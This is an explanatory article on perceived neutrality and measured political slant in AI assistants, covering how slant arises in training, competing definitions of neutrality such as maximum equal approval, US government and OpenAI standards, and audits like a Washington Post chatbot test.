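# Perceived Neutrality and Measured Slant: How Well Users' Trust in AI Assistants Fits the Facts

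## Perceived neutrality, measured slant and trust

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, to write and to do parts of their jobs. Some also ask them about politics, such as where a candidate stands, what a tariff has done to prices or whom to vote for. Critics worry that the answers favour one side and that readers take them to be impartial. Researchers have studied both concerns, mostly in the United States, where they usually measure slant by the divide between Democrats and Republicans.

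In February 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots and about a quarter of adults used them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Republicans and Democrats used them at almost the same rate. About four in ten adults searched for information with chatbots, and 13% got news from them.

A user might ask an assistant whether the minimum wage should rise and get a fluent, polite answer that makes no recommendation. The answer lists three reasons for a rise: low-paid workers would earn more, fewer of their families would be poor, and staff would stay longer in their jobs. It lists one reason against, that some employers would cut jobs or hours.

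The minimum wage is a contested topic, meaning that large groups disagree about it partly because their values differ. Economists can estimate how many jobs an increase would eliminate, but no estimate can settle how many lost jobs are acceptable in exchange for higher pay. An assistant has a slant if it systematically favours one side of such topics, rather than just giving a single lopsided reply.

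### How a slant gets in

The three-to-one answer could have arisen without anyone planning it. An assistant is built on a language model, a program whose billions of internal numbers encode patterns in text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) distinguishes this model from the assistant, the finished product, which also includes the company's standing instructions and filters. A slant can enter while either is being developed.

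Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in enormous collections of text. These collections have political leanings, though no one chooses them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six open training sets and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. On eight policy issues, the prevailing positions in the data correlated with the models' positions at an average of 0.88. This is a strong association, but it does not establish a cause, because Ceron and colleagues did not alter the data to see whether the models' positions would change.

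After the prediction stage, a model is still a poor assistant. In Timoneda's example, it is likely to continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with another question about Germany. The developer trains it further on examples of questions with good answers. Next, people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The developer then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Specialists call all training after the prediction stage post-training.

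An unintended slant can easily enter when raters rank answers. Suppose that most raters find the case for a higher minimum wage slightly more sympathetic than the case against it. They will tend to rank answers that dwell on that case higher, perhaps thinking only that these answers are clearer or kinder, and the model will generalise from thousands of such choices. Written guidelines do not remove the problem because, as Timoneda observes, they are themselves full of judgement calls. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) goes further, arguing that no stage of the process is purely factual or mechanical and that a developer cannot finish post-training without making choices.

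*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) provides direct evidence that post-training affects slant. The study tested seven models from seven companies before and after post-training. Each model was given disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of an aircraft that had crossed a border, and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, all three Western models had moved against China and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from no detectable preference to odds of roughly 18 to 1 in China's favour.

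This fits poorly with the view that the slant comes from the training text. However, the studies cover different subjects, disputes between states and welfare policy. The method may matter too, since Bladon and Bent allow that raw models could have leanings that a forced choice fails to reveal. Ceron and colleagues found that most raw models already leaned left, while the post-training sets they examined were more lopsided than the web text. The safest reading is that either pre-training or post-training can contribute, in proportions that vary with the topic and the company.

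The company's instructions can also slant an assistant's answers. A system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, and it can have effects the company didn't intend. According to an opinion piece in The New Republic (2026), xAI rewrote the prompt of its assistant Grok in July 2025 to embrace the politically incorrect, and Grok spent most of a day praising Hitler. A much milder instruction, such as to show warmth to people in hardship, might shift the minimum-wage answer without anyone noticing. Some changes to an assistant's answers are deliberate. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how Elon Musk, xAI's owner, promised a fix after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the next day's version named low fertility instead.

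The user's own history can also shift an answer. In the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary study from Princeton, 160 ChatGPT users sent election questions through their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, first with the assistant's memory of past conversations on and then with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small shift. The study's two AI judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The shift seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised, as it would in a minimum-wage answer that gave three reasons for one side and one for the other. It resembles sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Audits that query the bare model miss this shift because they record something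 closer to the default answer, the one a model gives when it has no special instructions about politics.

Developers disclose only part of this process, so an outsider who finds a slant usually cannot tell which step produced it or whether anyone intended it.

### Four questions about one answer

The perceived neutrality of the minimum-wage answer is the user's judgement that it favours no side, and we learn it by asking her. She may have counted the reasons and suspected that the answer favours one side. Or she may never have considered whether it was neutral, in which case a survey question will prompt an opinion she did not have while reading.

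Her opinion does not settle whether the answer is slanted. Nor does one reading of one answer, because an assistant words its replies differently each time, and the next user might get two reasons on each side. Measuring slant requires asking many questions, many times over, and applying a stated test to the answers. The result, called measured slant, always depends on the test. Counting reasons is a crude test, because the one reason against a rise might outweigh the three in favour, and a panel drawn from both parties might approve of the answer equally. The choice of test involves a dispute about what neutrality is, and Brookings notes that there is no widely accepted definition.

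A user relies on an assistant's answer when she acts on it, for example by voting on a ballot measure as the answer suggests rather than as she had planned. She can do this while holding almost any opinion of the assistant. The New Republic retells the story of Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat who faced 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and finished in half an hour. He compared the experience to having an expert in his corner. But he had asked which candidates fitted his own values, so he needed an assistant that would apply those values faithfully. An assistant with no leanings of its own would have helped him only to the extent that it did this.

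Whether she should rely on the assistant depends partly on its slant, partly on what she wants and partly on what she would use instead. A lopsided list is still useful as a quick stock of arguments, and she can ask for more reasons against. But it will mislead her about the balance of informed opinion, unless that opinion happens to divide three to one. An assistant with a mild lean may be a better source than a campaign leaflet. The ideal is calibrated trust, which means trusting each source as much as it deserves.

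Users can misjudge whether an answer is slanted, and their judgment does not always determine whether they rely on it. One user might notice a slant but rely on the answer anyway because it favors her side. Another might mistake a slanted answer for a neutral one but come to no harm because he had already made up his mind. A third might call an answer biased when a reasonable test would find it neutral, and so ignore good information. Only some of these combinations involve misplaced trust, and researchers cannot identify them from a survey of perceived neutrality alone, however large.

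### Accuracy and impartiality

Trust in a source can mean confidence that its statements are true, or confidence that it has not favoured a side in choosing and weighing them. All four reasons in the minimum-wage answer may be accurate, but a user who checked them would learn nothing about the reasons the answer left out. An answer with two reasons on each side might be even-handed but still wrong because it relies on an invented statistic.

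Official discussion tends to conflate accuracy and neutrality. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, published a proposal under which companies that steer their AI systems towards undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Its title, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), mentions only accuracy, but the FTC's announcement (2026) referred to "reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy", as if these were one expectation. The draft also makes accuracy depend on impartiality, stating in a passage quoted by the policy group TechFreedom (2026) that accurate predictions and good decisions depend on the absence of "undisclosed ideological biases". The draft's central statistic, according to The New Republic, is that consumers accept AI answers unchecked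 more than 90% of the time. That figure is relevant to whether consumers trust the answers to be accurate, but not to whether they think the answers are even-handed.

An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that truthfulness and political neutrality go together. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained small scoring models to prefer true statements to false ones, using everyday facts, scientific facts and similar material. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on political topics, including the minimum wage. In 11 of 12 cases the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, which the researchers had not expected. The tilt was strong on climate and labour unions and reversed on taxes. The researchers had removed the little political content they found in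 the training facts, and quirks of style did not explain most of the effect, so its cause remained unclear. The experiment cannot determine whether the truth favours left-leaning positions on some topics, as a reader on the left may suspect, or the collections of "facts" are themselves slanted, as a reader on the right may suspect. It does show that a developer who aims only at truth may still end up with a model that one side would call biased.

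### The common argument

Much of the concern about political slant in assistants rests on one argument, which is usually stated only briefly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots, says that these tools, "ostensibly viewed as 'neutral'", influence users in ways they are unaware of. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this impression an illusion of neutrality and attributes it in part to an encyclopedic tone and frequent references to studies. The full argument has four premises.

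1. Users see AI assistants as impartial.
2. Assistants are slanted on contested topics.
3. Users do not notice the slant.
4. Seeing a source as impartial makes people rely on it more.

Therefore, users trust assistants too much on contested topics.

Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false. Surveys would refute the claim that users see assistants as impartial if most users said that assistants favour a side, or rated them no more impartial than a newspaper. A large share of users with no view would also weaken it. Psychologists have a possible explanation for why users would believe assistants are impartial. It is the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine has typical machine qualities such as objectivity. But a shortcut that operates in the laboratory may not be strong enough to determine what the public thinks.

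The claim that assistants are slanted would be hard to defend if the slant vanished or reversed whenever researchers changed the test, or if the products people use gave balanced answers where the models alone had leaned. The claim can also go out of date, since companies replace their models every few months.

Whether users notice slant is hard to establish. The natural method is to have people rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. If ordinary users' blind ratings rose and fell with measured slant, that would show that they do notice it, at least when asked to look for it. The raters must see balanced answers too, because someone who calls every answer biased will be right about all the slanted ones. Partisans make a similar error with the news, known as the hostile media effect, when they see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. A rater looking for slant is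 also in a different position from someone who just wants an answer about the minimum wage.

A correlation cannot show that people rely on a source because they see it as impartial, since they may call it impartial because they already rely on it. An experiment could test the causal claim by giving everyone the same answer about the minimum wage, leading a random half to believe that the assistant is slanted, and measuring how far opinions move in each half. If opinions moved equally in both halves, the claim would fail. It would also need heavy qualification if people knowingly preferred sources that lean their way.

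Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. "Too much" implies a right amount, which is not specified in the premises. If the slant is slight and the user's other sources are worse, heavy reliance may be reasonable. The premises must also be true of the same people on the same topics. Suppose the people who see assistants as impartial mostly use them for recipes and spreadsheets, while those who ask about politics are warier. Then the conclusion could be true of hardly anyone even if each premise were true on average.

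## What makes an answer to a contested question neutral

Anyone who calls an answer slanted is comparing it with an unslanted one, but people disagree about what an unslanted answer would look like. They might want the assistant to decline to reply, give each side a paragraph, report what experts think, or do something else. These standards mostly lead to the same judgments on easy questions, so distinguishing them requires awkward ones.

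Three contested questions from American politics depend on values and facts to different degrees. Whether abortion should be legal depends mostly on values, and better data would change few minds. Whether the United States should raise its tariffs, the taxes it charges on imports, depends on both values and facts about prices and jobs, as the minimum wage does. Whether Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election is a question of fact. Courts, recounts and audits found no fraud large enough to have changed the result, yet a large share of Republican voters kept telling pollsters that Joe Biden had not legitimately won.

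### Refusal and equal space

An assistant that declines to discuss abortion cannot favour a side in what it writes. Fisher, Appel and colleagues, in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), list refusal as one way to approximate neutrality, because it keeps biased text out and users can hardly misread it. But refusal also withholds information from a woman who asks what her state's law allows. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals can keep minority groups from learning their rights, and that a model which refuses only one side's questions is biased. Refusing to discuss the 2020 election also does not correct a user who believes the false claim about it. OpenAI rejects the practice. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda",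 because it tacitly endorses whatever account already prevails.

Changing the subject is a softer way of refusing. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. This is harmless but barely helps the user. If the assistant had said that schools now get 30% of the budget, some users would have taken the figure as a recommendation.

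Most people who ask for balance probably mean equal space, which anyone can check with a word count. An answer on the minimum wage that gave three reasons for a rise and one against would fail this standard. The standard works tolerably well on abortion, with a paragraph for each side, although a writer can still give one side's best arguments and the other's worst. Two paragraphs also leave out the many Americans who want abortion to be legal in some circumstances but not in others.

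Giving two factual claims equal space creates false balance when one is well supported and the other is not, because it implies that the evidence is evenly divided. A paragraph on how Democrats stole the 2020 election, followed by one of the same length on how they did not, would misinform readers who took equal length to mean equal evidence. The problem is milder in the tariff question. Most economists agree that tariffs raise prices for domestic buyers, so an even split on that point would mislead, but an even split on whether the higher prices are worth paying would not.

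People also allege false balance in disputes about values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rate AI answers to divisive questions. One answer gave both sides of the debate over school vouchers, which let parents spend public money on private schooling. A participant complained, "There are not two sides of this coin". That would be a fair objection to an answer that gave two sides on who won the 2020 election, but here it mainly reflects how strongly the participant opposes vouchers.

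### Mirror-image requests and the midpoint

Another approach compares answers in pairs. If an assistant will write a spirited essay for legal abortion, it should write an equally spirited one against it. Evaluators can check whether the two requests got the same quality of help without knowing what a perfect answer looks like. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a related method, with test questions in five versions that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and use of facts should stay neutral whichever way the question leans.

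But someone has to decide which requests mirror each other. The counterpart of "explain how Democrats stole the 2020 election" might be "explain why the 2020 election was fair", in which case an assistant that helped equally with both would promote a falsehood half the time. Or the counterpart might be "explain how Republicans stole the 2016 election", and the assistant could treat both users alike by correcting them both. Symmetry also doesn't guarantee quality, since two refusals or two equally weak essays on tariffs would be symmetric.

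An assistant that instead aims for the midpoint of opinion still takes a political position, because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, moderate views are political too. On tariffs, it might recommend a moderate increase, which both free traders and protectionists would dislike. The midpoint can also be a view that hardly anyone holds. On the 2020 election, the point halfway between "stolen" and "not stolen" is that Democrats stole some of it.

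The midpoint also varies by country and over time. Nearly all Swedes support legal abortion and few Nigerians do. An assistant that followed national opinion would give the two countries opposite answers, and one that followed world opinion would look partisan in both. In the United States, Republican leaders championed free trade for decades before the party turned to tariffs under Donald Trump, and the centre of American opinion on trade shifted without any discovery about the effects of tariffs. If the midpoint defines neutrality, a party can change what counts as neutral by changing its own position. Researchers often give models opinion surveys and report how far the results fall from the centre or from the public's answers, but as Stray and colleagues note, nobody argues that either benchmark is neutral.

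### Every sizeable view, or the experts' view

The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Under Overton pluralism, an answer should include every view in that range, which in practice means every view that a sizeable group holds. On abortion, this is better than two equal paragraphs because it includes the views of people who think abortion is wrong but want it legal, and of people who would allow it only early in pregnancy. On tariffs, it would include the views of steelworkers, farmers who fear retaliation, and generals who want ships built at home.

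Answers that include every acceptable view get long. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure the proportion of acceptable views that an answer includes. Stray and colleagues object that this score improves with every view added, even when the extra length makes the answer harder to read or including one group's view puts another group off. It is also hard to decide which views are too marginal to include. Wikipedia's editors make that decision for articles, but an assistant has to make it for any question a user asks.

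Stray and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for k positions and the population is n people, the answer should represent every like-minded group of at least n/k people. With room for four positions, a group made up of a quarter of the public would qualify. Under this rule, a belief qualifies if enough people hold it, whatever its merits. The belief that Democrats stole the 2020 election would have qualified easily at the height of its popularity. An assistant could include it by reporting that many people believe it and that the courts rejected the evidence for it. That would be a good answer, but to produce it the assistant would need a rule about evidence in addition to the one about group size.

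One such rule is to report what experts agree on. It works better than any other standard for the 2020 election, because judges, auditors and election officials of both parties examined the question and reached the same conclusion. For tariffs, it settles the effect on prices, but economists are not trained to decide whether a country should pay more for steel so that it can make its own in wartime. On abortion, doctors can report the medical risks, but the moral status of the fetus is a question for philosophers, who disagree.

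People also disagree about who the experts are. According to Stray and colleagues, values affect which sources and methods a person finds credible, and most apparent disputes of fact may be disputes about sources and interpretation. A profession may also lean politically, and an assistant that relays its consensus could relay that lean. Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models, which had left-leaning preferences, raise the same difficulty.

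### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Each of these standards fails in some cases, which is consistent with what Fisher and colleagues argue about political neutrality. They define it as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

Part of the case that AI systems cannot be truly neutral comes from political philosophy. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Every position on the political spectrum is political, including the middle. Doing nothing tends to favour the stronger side, much as a country that stays out of a war may help the more powerful army. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. The rest of the case is technical. Training text and raters introduce biases, and replies vary, so even a model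 that was neutral on average would sometimes give a slanted answer.

These arguments differ in strength. The technical ones show that neutrality is hard to reach with current methods, not that it is impossible, and Fisher and colleagues themselves describe the obstacle as a current one. The argument about tolerance shows that an assistant cannot be neutral about tolerance itself. But two citizens who both accept tolerance and disagree about tariffs can still ask an assistant to treat them evenly.

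Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. They say it respects people's right to make up their own minds, fits the fact that reasonable people disagree, and suits a product meant for the whole public. But they also say that some users would rather have a model with opinions, some will see enforced balance as censorship, companies have free-speech rights, and an answer that includes every viewpoint can overwhelm its reader. Their final objection, which applies directly to the 2020 election, is that the information available to support different political views may differ in quality, so an assistant that treats the views evenly may have to repeat misinformation.

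They still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to the entire market. They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints and users' control over what they see.

| Technique | How it works | What it lacks, according to Fisher and colleagues |
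|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | The answer presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | A label describes the bias in an answer | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Users get the same answer whoever they are | User control |
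| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system that shares his or her leanings | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | A description sets out the whole system's bias | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | The market offers systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

No technique has all five qualities. Uniform neutrality comes closest, but its formal definition requires only that answers match from user to user, so an assistant could satisfy it by giving everyone in Texas and California the same one-sided case for tariffs. Reflective neutrality, which many people would call sycophancy, has the opposite weakness, since it could give a Republican and a Democrat different accounts of who won the 2020 election.

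Because the techniques have different drawbacks, Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing among them by context, for instance with a decision tree that sorts incoming questions. They expect this to work for "Where can I vote?" but to be difficult for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", which some people see as a scientific question and others as a political one.

### Maximum equal approval

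Leaving users' opinions unchanged is another possible test of neutrality, but an assistant can fail it without being biased. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) describes how a developer could apply the test, by measuring how people intend to vote before and after talking to the model and adjusting the model until the difference disappeared. But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds, and a model adjusted this way would work against that by arguing back, hiding information or even lying. If one side has the better arguments on tariffs, an honest answer should move some readers towards it.

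Stray proposed replacing these standards with maximum equal approval, which Stray and colleagues later made precise. They argue that an assistant cannot avoid taking some view unless it refuses to answer, so it should present both sides with their strongest arguments. Judging strength by persuasiveness alone would reward manipulation, and no test of fair persuasion is generally accepted, so they leave the judgement to people on the two sides. They expect these readers to rate an answer lower if it argues weakly for their own side or misleadingly for the other. In their view, neutrality serves the same purpose as in mediation, which works only if both parties trust the mediator. They prefer one information source that everyone trusts to separate sources trusted by hostile camps, though they accept that advocates may want their own AI.

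For a prompt x and a possible answer y, let s1(x, y) be the approval y gets from people on one side of the issue, and s2(x, y) the approval it gets from people on the other. A person's side depends on their answer to a standard survey question on the issue, not on their party, which helps with topics like tariffs that have split both parties. Each score can be the percentage who approve or an average rating. Stray and colleagues converted a five-point scale into numbers from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), with 0.5 as the midpoint.

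One answer beats another if it scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The Pareto frontier, P(x), is the set of answers that nothing beats. If an answer is off the frontier, some other answer would please one side more at no cost to the other. The maximum-equal-approval answer, y\*, is the one on the frontier where the two scores are closest:

y\* = the answer y in P(x) with the smallest |s1(x, y) − s2(x, y)|

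Suppose an assistant could give four answers to the tariff question, and supporters (s1) and opponents (s2) of higher tariffs scored them as follows.

| Answer | s1 | s2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No, because B and D beat it |
| D | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 | Yes |

Answer A reads like a supporters' leaflet. Both sides approve of C equally, perhaps because it is a string of platitudes that neither pleases nor offends, but both prefer B. This puts C off the frontier, so its gap of zero does not count. Of the remaining three answers, B has the smallest gap, so it is the neutral one. We would choose C if we looked only at equality, and could hardly separate B (0.665) from D (0.66) if we looked only at average approval.

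Stray and colleagues considered other ways to pick the most balanced answer, such as using the ratio of the two scores or taking the answer whose lower score is highest. These also select B. In theory the choice of method makes no difference, because the frontier should contain exactly one answer with equal scores. If it contained two, the one with the higher scores would beat the other. It will contain at least one if each side likes some answer more than the other side does, and if small changes in wording can shift approval by small amounts, leaving no gaps in the frontier.

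Researchers know the scores only of answers they have tested, so which answer counts as most neutral can depend on which ones they include. If B and D were missing from the example, no answer would beat C, and the definition would select it for its gap of zero even though neither side liked it. Stray and colleagues tested eight answers to each prompt. An answer written to give each side a paragraph was the most neutral more often than any other, although on abortion it lost 26% of conservatives' approval compared with an answer that argued only their side.

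Equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal parties equally only preserves the status quo. Stray and colleagues reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, so equal weighting helps it. They add that favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

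A deeper objection is that if the neutral answer is the one both sides approve of, neutrality becomes a matter of perception, and a slant that neither side can detect doesn't count as slant. It would then be hard to state the claim that users fail to notice slant, except about individuals or one side at a time. Both sides might also approve of a false answer. For example, an answer on tariffs could give twice the true figures for the jobs they save and the amount they add to prices, and each side might be pleased with the error that supports its view.

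In reply, Stray and colleagues limit the definition to questions of value. They ask, for example, whether people favour a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so that seeking approval pushes answers towards the facts, but they leave testing this to later studies. This check works only if readers can recognise an error and have a reason to object to it, and they might accept the tariff answer despite its two exaggerations.

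Seeking equal approval from both sides could make answers about the 2020 election less accurate, since many of the people who believed the fraud claim would mark down an answer that rejected it. A vague reply that serious questions remain might earn more equal approval than a true one. This is why the restriction to value questions matters so much, but it is hard to apply because, as Stray and colleagues say, most real controversies mix facts with values. A sensible assistant could state plainly that investigators found no decisive fraud, then seek both sides' approval for its account of how strict voting rules should be. Someone would still have to separate the factual questions from the value questions, which can't be done with approval scores.

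Stray and colleagues think that suppressing a widely held view is usually worse than repeating it, even if the view is harmful, because a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence. Some would still object that an assistant should not repeat harmful ideas at all, however many people hold them.

### Government and company definitions

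The US government has approached neutrality mainly through developers' intent. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be nonpartisan tools, which means developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain documents from vendors, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance relies on disclosure and sets no minimum score for models.

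A definition based on intent misses any slant that raters introduce unknowingly, and it depends on motives that, as Fisher and colleagues observe, nobody can fully discern. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma. This is one of the 20 divisive issues in the study by Stray and colleagues, and people who favour such programmes could reasonably reply that the order's definition of neutrality favours one side.

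OpenAI's October 2025 definition of political bias concerns the content of answers and lists five forms: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it with charged language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. Uneven coverage counts as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for one side. Similarly, under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should answer directly and avoid "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. The Spec's example, whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, gives little guidance on questions such as tariffs. The exception would let a model say that nobody stole the 2020 election without giving equal space to the claim that someone did. But whether an answer counts as neutral then depends on who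 decides which views are valid.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, described a document organised around five values, and much of the detailed guidance on style was removed. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a perspective, but it should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. This rules out reflective neutrality unless somebody requests it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so offer little help with difficult cases. Constantin's *OpenAI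 rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

The two official standards differ on who needs to know that an answer takes a side. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a business builds a product on OpenAI's model and instructs the model to speak as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks the model whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is a flat no, with reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, and says it generally allows businesses to do this, except for certain kinds of deliberate deception. Under the executive order's wording, a federal agency could accept such a product only if its users could readily find the instruction.

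## How political slant in AI assistants is measured

To measure slant against a definition of neutrality, someone has to choose the questions, the form in which an assistant must answer them, and the person or program that scores the answers. Any of these decisions can change the results by more than the difference between models. Some researchers have ordinary users rate the answers blind, but most audits rely on answer keys, journalists, experts or other language models.

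### The Washington Post test

A Washington Post test from June 2026 illustrates how much depends on these choices. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the newspaper put 30 political questions to six models. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written the questions to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The Post sent them through each model's API, the channel programmers use to query a model directly, so the answers came without the companies' usual instructions or any user's history. The Post added its own instructions, which began "Write no more than 30 words. Write at the 9th grade level" and also prohibited using the first person or giving the "essay" a title.

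A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the repeated answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the balance between left and right stayed fairly stable.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 24 of 30 answers (80%) and only right-leaning ones in one. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. The share of left-only answers was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. It was 50% for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and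 was the only model to offer an argument for conquering foreign territory.

OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. A critic of the test then repeated it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing one restriction after another. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell at every step.

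| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80% | 38% (43.3% in the Post's own test) |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions left out | 15.8% | 0% |

Unlike dropping the instructions, which changed how the models answered, dropping the fringe questions only changed which answers counted. The critic kept a question if at least 30% of Democrats favoured its left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured its right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, 19 of the 30 questions passed. GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers to the excluded questions about two-thirds of the time, and all of Claude's remaining left-only answers were to those questions. The exclusion is reasonable, since giving only arguments against conquest does not favour Democrats if hardly any Republicans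 want conquest either. But the 30% threshold is arbitrary, and the critic set it after the Post published its results.

Seemingly harmless instructions may have mattered too. The line about the title appeared to have a larger effect than the one about reading level, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side. But these differences were within the margin of error.

The word limit helps explain why the answers were one-sided, but not why they nearly always took the same side. A writer with no political leaning and room for only one argument would leave out the left's case about as often as the right's. GPT-5.5 left out the right's case 24 times and the left's once. The 11 fringe questions cannot account for all of this, because even if they all drew left-only answers, the other 13 such answers came from questions that divide the parties.

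The Post's method also favours the models because it counts an answer as balanced even if it sets out both sides and then recommends the left's position. The critic therefore had two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the answers to the 19 remaining questions for any preference between the sides. They found at least some leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, though only 21.1% failed to treat right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude the figure was 29.5%, and all of those answers treated the right's arguments seriously. When scoring each answer's overall leaning, they placed about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly on the left. They judged 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed.

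Both scorers came from the companies under test, so their scores call for some caution. On the simpler task of sorting answers into left, right and both, they agreed 85% to 94% of the time, and the critic's own reading of 30 answers matched the labels exactly.

Depending on how slant is measured, GPT-5.5 could be said to slant left in 80%, 34%, 16% or 73% of its answers. The 80% figure is the most relevant to someone who wants a verdict in a sentence or two, and the 73% figure to someone who asks an ordinary question about a live dispute and might be swayed by a mild preference. None of the four is ChatGPT's overall rate of slanted answers.

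### Questionnaires and forced choices

Researchers first used a simpler method, giving the model a political quiz written for people, such as the Political Compass. They asked whether it agreed with each of a list of statements on economic and social issues, and the quiz's formula converted the answers into a position on its scales. Careful researchers repeat the quiz with the statements reordered and reworded to check whether the result changes.

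Most tests have placed AI assistants on the political left. In early 2023, a team from Munich and Hamburg found that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2024) found that it favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the United Kingdom, according to *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*. Brookings later gave quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as power shifted in Washington. In *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* ("Leftists, libertarians, opponents of eugenics"), published in July 2026, Antipov reported on a test run dozens of times on 16 leading models. Fifteen consistently landed on the libertarian left, and changing the order or wording of the questions made almost no difference.

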